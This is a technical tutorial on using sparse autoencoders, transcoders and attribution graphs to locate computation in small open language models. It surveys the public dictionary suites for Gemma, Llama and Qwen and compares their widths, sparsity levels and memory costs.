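# Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing for locating computation in small open language models

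## What it means to locate computation inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Training sets its parameters, which number from about a hundred million to many billions, and engineers cannot read rules directly from them. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a particular model gets from its input to its output. Researchers in this field locate a computation by identifying the internal quantities that carry particular information, specifying the layer and the word at which they occur, and showing by experiment that the output depends on them.

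*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) studies an 18-layer model that completes the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% confidence. Somewhere inside, the model has combined a person's name with a request for a sport. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) helps to find where by breaking the model's internal state at one point into a small number of active parts, many of which have a recognisable meaning. A circuit tracer draws a graph of how such parts activate one another and lead to one predicted word. Both tools are free to use on open models of roughly 0.1 to 14 billion parameters.

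### From tokens to logits

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. Each layer then adds its output to the vector at every token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) called this running sum the residual stream. The vector has 512 entries in Pythia-70M, one of the smallest models in this literature, and 1,024 in Pythia-410M.

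Each layer makes two additions. In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, slightly simplified, with $\mathbf{x}^{(l,t)}$ for the residual stream that enters layer $l$ at token $t$:

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = \mathbf{x}^{(l,t)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}\left(\mathbf{x}^{(l,t)};\, \mathbf{x}^{(l,1:t)}\right)$$

$$\mathbf{x}^{(l+1,t)} = \mathbf{x}_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\left(\mathbf{x}_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\right)$$

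The first line is attention. A layer has several attention heads, $h$, and each head computes a set of weights over the current token and the earlier ones (its attention pattern), then copies a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the current one. The second line is the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. It handles each position separately: it multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, passes each number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the neurons. (Pythia models feed the same input to attention and MLP in parallel, a detail that changes nothing below.)

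After the last layer, one more matrix converts the residual stream at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities. Raising one token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7.

Every part of the network only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the earlier layers contributed. It therefore makes sense to trace a computation by asking what each contribution did. An MLP acts on each position separately, so information computed at "Jordan" can reach the final word "of" only through attention.

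### Why single neurons are hard to read

Language models mostly can't be understood by examining neurons one by one and noting what makes each fire, although this sometimes works. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so an analyst learns very little from knowing that one is active. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

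The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with a tiny network trained to compress five input properties of differing importance into two dimensions. When all five properties were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

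Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so switching one property fully on also gives a reading of cos 72° ≈ 0.31 on both of its neighbours and −0.81 on the other two. A function that sets negative numbers to zero removes the −0.81s, but the 0.31s remain as noise, which the paper calls interference. This does little harm if neighbours are seldom on together. High-dimensional spaces have much more room than the plane, because the number of almost-perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) requires far fewer concepts active at once than neurons, and far fewer neurons than concepts. Rare concepts therefore suit superposition best, while *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that frequent ones may need dedicated directions with less interference.

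If there are more directions than neurons, the directions cannot all line up with single neurons, so some neurons are polysemantic. In the residual stream, there is little reason to expect directions to line up with individual coordinates, because nothing in the architecture makes those coordinates special. It is less certain how far the toy result applies to real networks, and Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear what to generalise.

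Bricken and colleagues tried training models without superposition, even allowing only one neuron to fire at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain why with a small calculation. Suppose a model has a single on/off neuron and the data contain four equally common, mutually exclusive situations, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires for only one situation, the model predicts that case perfectly and assigns equal probability to three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires for two of the four, the model always assigns equal probability to two tokens, for a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favors the polysemantic neuron even without superposition, so researchers mostly leave the model as it is and look for better units afterwards.

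Much of this literature uses "feature" both for the concepts that a model supposedly stores and for the units that a tool extracts. In this report, "feature" always means a unit that a tool extracts. Whether these units match the model's concepts is an open question, and Bricken and colleagues were agnostic about whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

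### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE is a small separate network that someone trains on activations recorded from a finished language model. It takes an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ with $n$ entries, converts it into a much longer list $\mathbf{f}$ of $M$ feature activations, and tries to rebuild $\mathbf{x}$ from that list. In the form that McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, use for Google's Gemma 3 models:

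$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}) \qquad\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

The first equation is the encoder. Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a pattern, and a feature's activation measures how well $\mathbf{x}$ matches its pattern. The second equation is the decoder. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the model's activation space, and the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is a sum of these directions, each scaled by its feature's activation. The set of directions is called the dictionary, though people also use that word for the whole trained autoencoder.

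Training minimises a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \, S(\mathbf{f})$$

The squared error rewards accurate reconstruction. The penalty $S$ rewards using few features, and the number $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two. In 2023 $S$ was usually the L1 norm, the sum of the activations; McDougall and colleagues penalise the number of active features directly. Averaged over tokens, that number is the dictionary's L0, the usual measure of how sparse it is. The function $\sigma$ keeps activations from going negative, and three versions are common:

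- ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones alone.
- TopK keeps the $K$ largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero.
- JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero and leaves values above it unchanged, with a separate threshold for each feature.

A worked case with invented numbers makes this concrete. Let activations have two dimensions and the dictionary three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Let the encoder use the same three vectors as its patterns, with no biases. The activation to encode is $\mathbf{x}$ = (1.3, 1.5). Multiplying it with each pattern gives

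- feature 1: 1.3
- feature 2: 1.5
- feature 3: 0.6 × 1.3 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.98

With a JumpReLU threshold of 1.8 on every feature, only feature 3 stays active. The reconstruction is 1.98 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.188, 1.584), which differs from $\mathbf{x}$ by (0.112, −0.084), a squared error of 0.0196. Features 1 and 2, at 1.3 and 1.5, would together reconstruct $\mathbf{x}$ exactly. If the penalty is $\lambda$ times the number of active features and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the loss is 0.0196 + 0.1 ≈ 0.12 with feature 3 alone and 0.2 with features 1 and 2, so training favours the single feature. If $\lambda$ is 0.01 instead, the losses are about 0.03 and 0.02, and training favours the pair. A dictionary's description of a model therefore depends partly on the $\lambda$ its trainer chose.

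The same example shows why many newer dictionaries don't use plain ReLU. Because a ReLU has no threshold, silencing features 1 and 2 would take a bias of −1.5, which would also cut feature 3 from 1.98 to 0.48. TopK and JumpReLU avoid this by setting which features are active separately from how strongly they activate.

Real dictionaries are far larger. Bricken and colleagues recorded 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons and trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. They mostly analyzed one with 4,096 features. An SAE can recover thousands of feature activations from 512 numbers only because nearly all of those activations are zero on any given token. Stronger recovery algorithms exist, but the team chose an SAE partly because a very powerful method might extract information that the language model itself cannot use. An SAE resembles an MLP layer, so it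 should be able to extract about as much information as an MLP layer can.

Researchers who looked for a single number to measure a dictionary's quality did not find a satisfactory one. Error and L0 are easy to measure, but a low value of either does not guarantee that the features mean anything.

### What the model represents, and how one thing leads to the next

An SAE describes the model's state at one place. One trained on the residual stream halfway up a model might show that a basketball feature is active on the last word of the Jordan prompt, but not what made it active. Finding the cause requires tracing the computation through the MLPs, which is hard to do with SAEs. As Dunefsky and colleagues point out, an SAE feature is typically a blend of a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so following an early feature's influence on a later one means following them all. There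 are shortcuts, but they describe the connection on only one input. For example, an experiment might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature on a certain sentence. It wouldn't show whether English surnames would do the same, or whether the Polish feature fires without the later one on other sentences.

A transcoder gets around this with a single change to the SAE. The encoder and decoder equations stay as they were. The input $\mathbf{x}$ is now what goes into an MLP, and the training target is what comes out:

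$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TC}} = \|\text{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) - \text{TC}(\mathbf{x})\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_1$$

A transcoder imitates a step of computation, whereas an SAE redescribes an activation. The transcoder's encoder patterns are in the MLP's input space and its decoder directions are in the MLP's output space, so one feature means roughly "when this is present, add that". An analyst can then replace the MLP with the transcoder and skip the neurons. The direct link between two features at the same token becomes the earlier feature's activation times a fixed number that depends only on the weights. That number can help address the surname questions for all inputs at once.

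Transcoder features seem about as readable as SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues looked at 50 random features of each kind from layer 15 of Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. Because the samples were small and the judges had invented transcoders, this result doesn't show that transcoder features are more readable.

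An attribution graph uses transcoders for every layer of a model to show the direct effects among input tokens, active features and output logits for one prompt. Some transcoders write only to their own layer's MLP output, while others also write to those of later layers, and this choice affects the graph's shape.

### Ablation, steering, coverage and faithfulness

A feature can track a concept perfectly without the model using it. To test whether the model uses a feature, researchers change the feature's activation during a run and observe the effect on the output. Setting the activation to zero is called ablation. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) describes a feature that activates on certain apostrophes. Ablating it lowered the logit of "s" more than that of any other token, as expected if the model uses the feature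 to complete words like "let's".

Steering sets the activation to some other value, often several times its normal size or below zero. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, gave Gemma 2 2B the prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", which it normally continues in Spanish. When they held a group of Spanish-language features at −2 times their original values, the model continued in English, with something about the Boston Celtics. The paper calls this ablation, but by the definition above it is steering. A factor of −2 removes more than the features had contributed, so the result shows that these directions can control the output language but is weaker evidence of how much they contributed in the undisturbed run.

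Coverage is how much of the computation behind an output the instrument represents. Ameisen and colleagues use "sufficiency" and "completeness" for closely related measures. Part of what the instrument misses is reconstruction error, like the (0.112, −0.084) left over in the worked case, and part is outside its scope. Transcoders replace only the MLPs, and the standard graph takes the attention patterns as given, so it can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did.

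Faithfulness is whether the steps that the instrument shows are the steps that the model takes. Two programs can both return 56 for 7 × 8, one from a stored table and the other by repeated addition, and checking their answers won't distinguish them. Similarly, a transcoder could match an MLP without error on all its training text and still have learned a different function. Disturbing the model and its stand-in in the same way and comparing how they react can expose the difference. Ameisen and colleagues call this property mechanistic faithfulness. Dunefsky and colleagues use "faithfulness" for how closely a transcoder's output matches the MLP's, which is nearer to coverage. Coverage and faithfulness are separate properties, since a graph may miss half of what went into a prediction and be right about the rest, or reproduce the full prediction through steps that the model never took.

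### Origins, and the models people study

These tools are recent. Cunningham and colleagues published SAEs for Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M in September 2023, and Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, published their study of a one-layer model on 4 October. Both groups adapted sparse dictionary learning, a technique from the 1990s. In June 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues explored transcoders, which others had proposed but not explored. Ameisen and colleagues introduced attribution graphs on 27 March 2025, using their 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model whose weights Anthropic does not publish. On 29 May, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for open models, claiming only that its graphs "(partially)" reveal the steps behind an output.

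The small open models here are mainly GPT-2 small (about 120 million parameters), the Pythia models from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, Google's Gemma 2 2B and the 270M, 1B and 4B versions of Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, and Alibaba's Qwen3 from 0.6 billion parameters upwards (the tracing library supports sizes up to 14 billion). Their weights are public, and outsiders need the weights to record or change activations. All of these models have ready-made dictionaries, so users can skip training their own, which is the step that takes the most compute.

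Tracing small models also requires only modest hardware. Hanna and colleagues recommend a single graphics processor with at least 15 GB of memory for Gemma 2 2B, or up to 40 GB for larger models. Gemma 2 2B can also be traced on the free tier of Google Colab, a browser-based computing service. However, small models lack the full range of behaviour of large ones. Ameisen and colleagues found that the features of Claude 3.5 Haiku often represented richer abstractions than those of their 18-layer model, so a mechanism that is absent from a 2-billion-parameter model may be present in a larger one.

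## Choosing a model and a set of dictionaries

Before tracing anything, a researcher needs a model that can do the task in question and a set of dictionaries for that model. A quick way to check the first requirement is to run the prompt and see how much probability the model puts on the right token. Small models often fail. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode, acknowledges that the mechanisms people find in small models are often less exciting than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Small models can still do some tasks worth tracing. GPT-2 small can continue "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year, and Gemma 2 2B can name the capital of the state containing Dallas. It makes sense to use the smallest model that can do the task, because almost every option below takes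 more computing resources as the number of layers grows.

The second requirement rules out far more models, since most open models have no public dictionaries at all.

### What exists for small open models

Neuronpedia, a free website for browsing and steering features, keeps a long list of public dictionaries. These are the main ones for recent small models, along with the larger sizes in the same suites. "Chat" means the instruction-tuned version of a model, which its developer trained further to answer users.

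| Suite | Models | Kind and site | Layers | Width | L0 | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B, 9B, part of 27B | SAEs on residual stream, attention output, MLP output; PLTs for 2B | All for 2B and 9B | 16k, more at some layers | Several per site | Base; some SAEs for 9B chat |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | SAEs on the same three sites; PLTs | All | 16k, 256k | 10, 100 | Base and chat |
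| Gemma Scope 2, wider sweep | Same | Same | Four per model | 16k to 256k; 1M for the residual stream | 10, 50, 150 | Base and chat |
| Gemma Scope 2 CLTs | Gemma 3 270M, 1B | CLTs | All | 256k, 512k | 50, 150 | Base and chat |
| circuit-tracer PLTs | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | PLTs | All | 16k for Gemma 2 | – | Base for Gemma 2 |
| circuit-tracer CLTs | Gemma 2 2B | CLTs | All | 426k or 2.5M in total | – | Base |
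| circuit-tracer CLTs | Llama 3.2 1B | CLTs | All | 524k in total | – | – |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 1.7B, 8B; Qwen3.5 2B, 9B, 27B | Residual-stream SAEs | All | 32k for the 2B, 64k for the 9B | 50 or 100 | Base for the 2B |
| Gemma 4 SAEs | Gemma 4 E2B, 31B | Residual-stream SAEs | 17 (E2B), 30 (31B) | 64k (E2B), 128k (31B) | – | Base, going by the names |
| Qwen 3.5 SAEs | Qwen3.5 | SAEs | – | – | – | – |
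| Olmo 3 SAEs | Olmo 3 7B, 32B | SAEs | – | – | – | – |

Where there is a dash, the configuration file that comes with the weights is the place to look.

Hanna and colleagues trained most of the circuit-tracer dictionaries themselves, using plain ReLU, and took the Gemma 2 PLTs from Gemma Scope. Alibaba released Qwen-Scope in spring 2026. The 2B version has 32,768 features, 16 times the length of the residual vector, and exactly 50 are active on each token, according to Qwen's model card. A secondary summary, *Qwen-Scope SAEs Unlock Actionable LLM Internals*, lists 50 or 100 active features per token for the whole suite. Neuronpedia hosts the 64k version on its *qwen3.5-9b* page.

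The newest models have the least coverage. Neuronpedia's *Gemma-4-E2B* page shows an SAE from June 2026 at layer 17, the middle of the model's 35 layers, and Chanin's *Gemma 4 SAEs* offers one at layer 30 of the 31B model. That is enough to look for a concept halfway through the model, but a graph needs a transcoder at every layer, and the current list of transcoders from Hanna and colleagues has none for Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 or Olmo 3. Anyone who wants graphs without training dictionaries therefore has to use models about a generation old. The list does now include the Gemma 3 PLTs, and TopK transcoders for Llama 3 8B Instruct have also worked since Hanna and colleagues released version 0.5.0 of the library in April 2026.

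Unlike the other small models, Qwen3-1.7B has dictionaries for its attention layers as well as its MLPs, trained by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia can draw graphs with both. For an attention feature, these graphs list the features that caused it to attend from one position to another, whereas the standard graph takes that attention as given.

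Dictionaries labelled "256k" and "262k" both have 262,144 (2^18) features. The names of the circuit-tracer CLTs count features across all layers. The "2.5M" dictionary for Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers of about 98,000 features each, as Neuronpedia's *6-CLT-HP* page shows for one layer. The "426k" dictionary works out to 16,384 features per layer, so it is no wider at each layer than the Gemma Scope PLTs.

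### Gemma Scope 2 in detail

Gemma Scope 2 is the most complete of these suites. Google DeepMind (2025) released it on 19 December 2025, although its interpretability team had already cut back its basic research on SAEs. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs at three sites in each layer: the concatenated outputs of the attention heads, before the layer's last attention matrix mixes them; the MLP's output after normalisation; and the residual stream at the end of the layer. Each site in each layer has four SAEs, one for each combination of width (16k or 256k) and target L0 (10 or 100). That makes 408 SAEs for the 34 layers of Gemma 3 4B, and another 408 for the chat version.

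Four layers in each model have more options, including an L0 of 50 and residual-stream SAEs with up to a million features. These layers are roughly 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through the model, which in the 4B model means layers 9, 17, 22 and 29. The same four layers also have a crosscoder, a dictionary in which each feature reads from one layer and reconstructs the residual stream at that layer and the later ones in the group. PLTs cover every layer of every model, but CLTs exist only for the 270M and 1B models.

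The training loss for Gemma Scope 2 penalises the squared difference between the number of active features and a target, rather than adding a fixed penalty for each active feature as the basic recipe does. A dictionary labelled "L0 of 50" should therefore have an L0 near 50. The team also used Matryoshka training, which makes the first part of a dictionary reconstruct the activation on its own, then a larger part, and so on up to the full width. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* explains that this reduces feature absorption, in which a narrow feature takes over some of the cases that a broad one should cover.

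A further penalty targets features that fire very often. In its aggressive form, it removed every feature active on more than 10% of tokens. McDougall and colleagues wanted rare features partly because they score as easier to interpret on automated tests, although the difference was slight on Gemma 3 1B. But if the model represents something relevant to half of all tokens, a dictionary without frequent features presumably has to split it into pieces or leave it in the reconstruction error.

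For the chat models, the team continued training the finished base dictionaries on activations from chat conversations. The user prompts came from two public collections, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the Gemma chat models generated the replies. Because each chat dictionary starts as a copy of its base counterpart, it is practical to compare the two feature by feature.

### Site, width and L0

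The residual stream contains whatever the model has computed so far at a token, so it is the natural place to look for a concept when nobody knows which part of the network produced it. An SAE on the attention output shows only what that layer's heads brought in from other positions, and one on the MLP output shows only what the MLP added. But McDougall and colleagues found that inserting an SAE's reconstruction into the running model raised prediction loss more in the residual stream than at the other two sites, even though the SAEs missed a similar share of the variance at all three. This is to be expected, because an error in the residual stream affects everything the model has computed so far, while an error in one MLP's output affects one contribution among many.

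For finding or steering a trait, Google DeepMind recommends residual-stream SAEs with 256k features and a medium L0 of 30 to 60. Medium L0s are available only at the four chosen depths, and other layers offer only 10 or 100. The announcement defines the highest L0 band as 90 to 150, but the model card from McDougall and colleagues gives 60 to 150. The model card also suggests 64k features as an alternative to 256k. Each dictionary's configuration file lists its exact L0.

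A higher L0 gives a more accurate reconstruction and more features to read on each token. For residual-stream SAEs on Gemma 3 1B, McDougall and colleagues found that raising either the L0 or the width improved the reconstruction but had little effect on automated interpretability scores. This is weak evidence that wider dictionaries are better overall, because there is no satisfactory measure of a dictionary's quality.

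Wider dictionaries take more memory, which matters most when many layers are involved. Gemma 3 4B has a residual vector of 2,560 entries. A dictionary with 262,144 (256k) features needs an encoder row and a decoder column of that length for each feature, or about 1.3 billion numbers in total. At 2 bytes each, that is 2.7 GB, which is fine for a single SAE. Transcoders of this width for all 34 layers take about 91 GB, whereas the 16k versions take less than 6 GB altogether. Google DeepMind suggests 16k for graphs if 256k is too resource-intensive.

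### SAE or transcoder

One SAE at one layer may be enough to learn whether the model represents the user's anger, or what changes if someone amplifies the feature for it. Explaining how the model computed that representation requires transcoders. Their features describe only what the MLPs do, so information that attention merely copies from an earlier word won't show up as a feature at the new position.

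Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders at least match SAEs in sparsity, accuracy and readability, so quality isn't a strong reason to prefer either.

### Per-layer or cross-layer transcoders

Suppose that a model works out "Texas" at layer 7 and makes use of it until layer 20. With PLTs, similar Texas features may appear at layer after layer, and the graph fills up with near-copies. A cross-layer transcoder can represent all of this with one feature that keeps writing. In the notation of Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, with $\mathbf{z}_\ell$ for the feature activations at layer $\ell$, the reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell'$ is a sum over that layer and all the earlier ones:

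$$\hat{\mathbf{m}}_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell \to \ell'}\, \mathbf{z}_\ell + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'}$$

Each pair of layers in the sum needs its own decoder block. In a model with $L$ layers, features at the first layer need $L$ blocks, features at the second need $L-1$, and so on down to 1, for a total of $L(L+1)/2$, whereas a set of PLTs needs $L$. For a 26-layer model such as Gemma 2 2B, that is 351 blocks, compared with 26 for PLTs.

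Llama 3.2 1B, for example, has 16 layers and a residual vector of 2,048 entries. With 65,536 features per layer, each encoder or decoder block contains about 134 million numbers. PLTs need 16 encoder and 16 decoder blocks, or 4.3 billion parameters. A CLT needs 16 encoder and 136 decoder blocks, or 20.4 billion parameters, compared with about one billion in the model itself.

A fair comparison should give both designs the same number of parameters, and Lindsey and colleagues did roughly that. They trained transcoders of several designs on GPT-2 small, using 100 million tokens. The PLTs had 131,072 features per layer and the CLTs had 32,768. Counting all encoder and decoder vectors across the model's 12 layers, the PLTs have 3.1 million vectors and the CLTs have 2.9 million. They then built graphs for 260 hand-picked prompts and compared replacement scores, the share of influence on the output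 that traces back to input tokens rather than error nodes.

CLTs generally did better than PLTs, despite having a quarter as many features per layer, but PLTs were "not dramatically worse". CLTs with JumpReLU did best. The choice of activation function made less difference. ReLU and TopK were also reasonable, and TopK needed less tuning. Incremental CLTs save memory by making features from different layers share the decoder that writes to a given layer. They scored about the same as PLTs, although adding a skip connection brought them close to full CLTs. Further training to match the whole model's output did not raise the score.

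The evidence that cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) outperform per-layer transcoders (PLTs) comes mainly from one very small model, but Lindsey and colleagues found the same on Llama 3.2 1B, and McDougall and colleagues found that CLTs gave sparser graphs on Gemma 3. If a good CLT exists for the model, it will probably give a more compact graph, but that graph can show as a single step something that the model does in ten. PLTs are available for many more models, which seems worth a slightly lower replacement score.

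### The disagreement over skip connections

A skip transcoder adds one more matrix, which sends the MLP's input straight to the output without going through any features:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{skip}}\,\mathbf{x}$$

A skip connection adds a matrix that can handle the part of an MLP's computation that is close to linear, leaving the features to describe the rest. Google DeepMind calls skip connections "strictly beneficial" and recommends them for graphs. Lindsey and colleagues found that on GPT-2, skip connections did not significantly improve the replacement score of per-layer transcoders (PLTs) and usually lowered it, except when very few features were active. On the 1B Llama, skip PLTs had some advantage over plain PLTs, though less than cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) did.

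The two groups mostly measured different things. McDougall and colleagues showed that skip connections reduce reconstruction error at a given L0, and Lindsey and colleagues agree. McDougall and colleagues' other evidence is a graph for one prompt, "The National Data Authority (N", on the chat version of Gemma 3 1B, where skip transcoders needed fewer features to account for a given share of the influence. Lindsey and colleagues used 260 prompts.

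Lindsey and colleagues also suggest why a better reconstruction might not give a better graph. The skip matrix passes along everything in the MLP's input, including errors left by earlier transcoders. All of this counts toward reconstruction accuracy, but only the part that came from earlier features counts toward the replacement score, so inherited errors still lower that score.

Skip connections may help more in larger or newer models, since GPT-2 is the only model on which they clearly failed. For Gemma 3, the sensible default is to follow Google DeepMind's advice. The suite includes PLTs with and without skip connections, so a user who sees a lot of influence from error nodes can rerun the same prompt with the other version.

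### How sparse the dictionary should be

Software prunes a graph before anyone reads it, deleting the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. Sparsity can therefore come from training, pruning, or both. Lindsey and colleagues compared equally sparse graphs made from transcoders with different L0s and different amounts of pruning. Replacement scores were lower when the sparsity came from training alone or too heavily from pruning. They estimate that the best training L0 is about 5 to 10 times the number of features per token wanted in the final graph.

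Lindsey and colleagues' L0s count features across all layers of a graph, whereas the L0 in a PLT's name refers to one layer, so the two aren't directly comparable. On a 26-layer model, PLTs with an L0 of 10 put about 260 features per token into the graph. Pruning by a factor of 5 to 10 leaves 26 to 52, which a person can just about work through on a short prompt. With an L0 of 100, the graph starts with 2,600 features per token and still has at least 260 after pruning. The small L0 is therefore the better choice for Gemma 3 graphs. Neuronpedia hosts a small-L0 PLT with a skip connection for layer 26 of the 4B chat model (*26-GEMMASCOPE-2-TRANSCODER-262K*).

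The L0s of 50 and 150 for the Gemma Scope 2 CLTs are probably totals across all layers, because Google DeepMind's engineers define their CLT training target that way in an appendix to the joint study. If so, only the 150 version leaves room for pruning.

### Memory

For tracing, the transcoders usually take more memory than the model. The library by Hanna and colleagues keeps the decoders on disk and loads them as needed, so a model with its transcoders takes about as much memory as the model alone. This allows Gemma 2 2B to fit on Colab's free T4 GPU, which has 15 GB of memory, in a machine with 12.7 GB of RAM. A smaller model will not necessarily run there. The library's demonstration for Llama 3.2 1B, which is half the size, requires a local GPU. Gemma 3 per-layer transcoders work only with the library's second, experimental backend, which is slower and uses more memory.

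Doubling the length of a prompt roughly doubles the number of active features and quadruples the size of the table of direct effects between them. By default, the library limits a graph to 7,500 feature nodes. A ten-token prompt to Gemma 3 1B produces about 2,600 nodes with an L0 of 10 and about 26,000 with an L0 of 100.

People without any hardware can draw graphs for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B on Neuronpedia's website.

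### Training dictionaries from scratch

Sometimes no suite fits, for example because the model is new or heavily fine-tuned, and one has to train new dictionaries. PLTs are easier to train than CLTs because one can train a few layers at a time. A CLT's layers must all be trained together, and its decoders take up most of the memory. Lindsey and colleagues recommend storing the parameters in 16 bits but found that Adam, the usual optimiser, generally needs its two running averages per parameter in 32 bits. For the 20.4-billion-parameter Llama CLT, that adds up to about 200 GB before gradients and activations, which is too much for one 80 GB processor.

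CLT-Forge is a free library that splits the features of a CLT across several GPUs. Draye and colleagues used it to train the Llama 3.2 1B dictionary described above on 300 million tokens of web text in 17 hours, using one machine with eight H100 GPUs. Compression reduced the storage needed for the activations from about 20 TB to about 4 TB, though rounding the numbers to 8 bits introduced a 12.5% error. The library's CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama reach replacement scores of about 0.8, so roughly a fifth of the influence in their graphs comes from error nodes.

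A small group can save disk space by computing activations during training and discarding them after use. Researchers normally store many activations so that they can shuffle those from different texts before training. Lindsey and colleagues found that skipping the shuffle made training less stable but hardly changed the final result. TopK is a good choice for a first attempt because it lets researchers set the L0 directly, although it tends to leave many features that never activate.

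### Using base dictionaries on chat models

Most dictionaries are trained on base models, but the behaviours people most want to explain, such as refusing a request, often belong to chat models. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a base model's dictionary could in principle no longer fit the chat model.

Dictionaries trained on a base model often seem to fit its chat version too. McDougall and colleagues cite their group's earlier paper, "SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models", and report that moving a dictionary to a chat model typically does not require replacing a large share of its features. Hanna and colleagues include a demonstration that uses transcoders from the base model to trace the chat version of Gemma 2 2B.

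Neither of these shows that a base dictionary captures what chat training added. A feature for refusing requests is unlikely to appear in a dictionary trained on web pages, and a base dictionary could reconstruct chat activations fairly well on average while missing it. A base dictionary will probably also do poorly on the markers that open and close each turn of a conversation. A user who has to apply one to a chat model can compare its reconstruction error on a sample of chats with its error on ordinary text, and check the tokens where the behaviour occurs separately. Gemma 3 has dictionaries trained on its chat models, so its users don't need to rely on base dictionaries.

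### Which dictionary for which task

The entries below favour existing dictionaries that work with free software. The circuit-tracer list does not include the Gemma 3 CLTs, so the CLT row names other models.

| Task | Model | Dictionary | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a first graph | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma Scope PLTs | None beyond a free Colab session or a browser |
| Find a concept or steer with it | Gemma 3 chat, smallest size that shows the behaviour | Residual-stream SAE, 256k, L0 of 30 to 60 | Four layers to choose from |
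| See what one layer's attention or MLP added | Gemma 3 | Attention-output or MLP-output SAE at that layer | L0 of 10 or 100 at most layers |
| Trace a chat behaviour | Gemma 3 1B or 4B chat | Skip PLTs, 16k, L0 of 10 | Slower, experimental backend |
| Get the most compact graph | Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.2 1B | CLT | Larger dictionary; one feature may stand for many steps |
| Find out why a head attended to a word | Qwen3-1.7B | OpenMOSS attention and MLP dictionaries | One model only |
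| Compare a mechanism across model sizes | Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | circuit-tracer PLTs | Up to 40 GB of graphics memory |
| See what chat training changed | Gemma 3 | Matching base and chat SAEs | Features may drift during fine-tuning |
| Study a 2026 model | Gemma 4 or Qwen3.5 | Residual-stream SAE | Graphs require training transcoders first |

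## Finding features with a sparse autoencoder and checking what they mean

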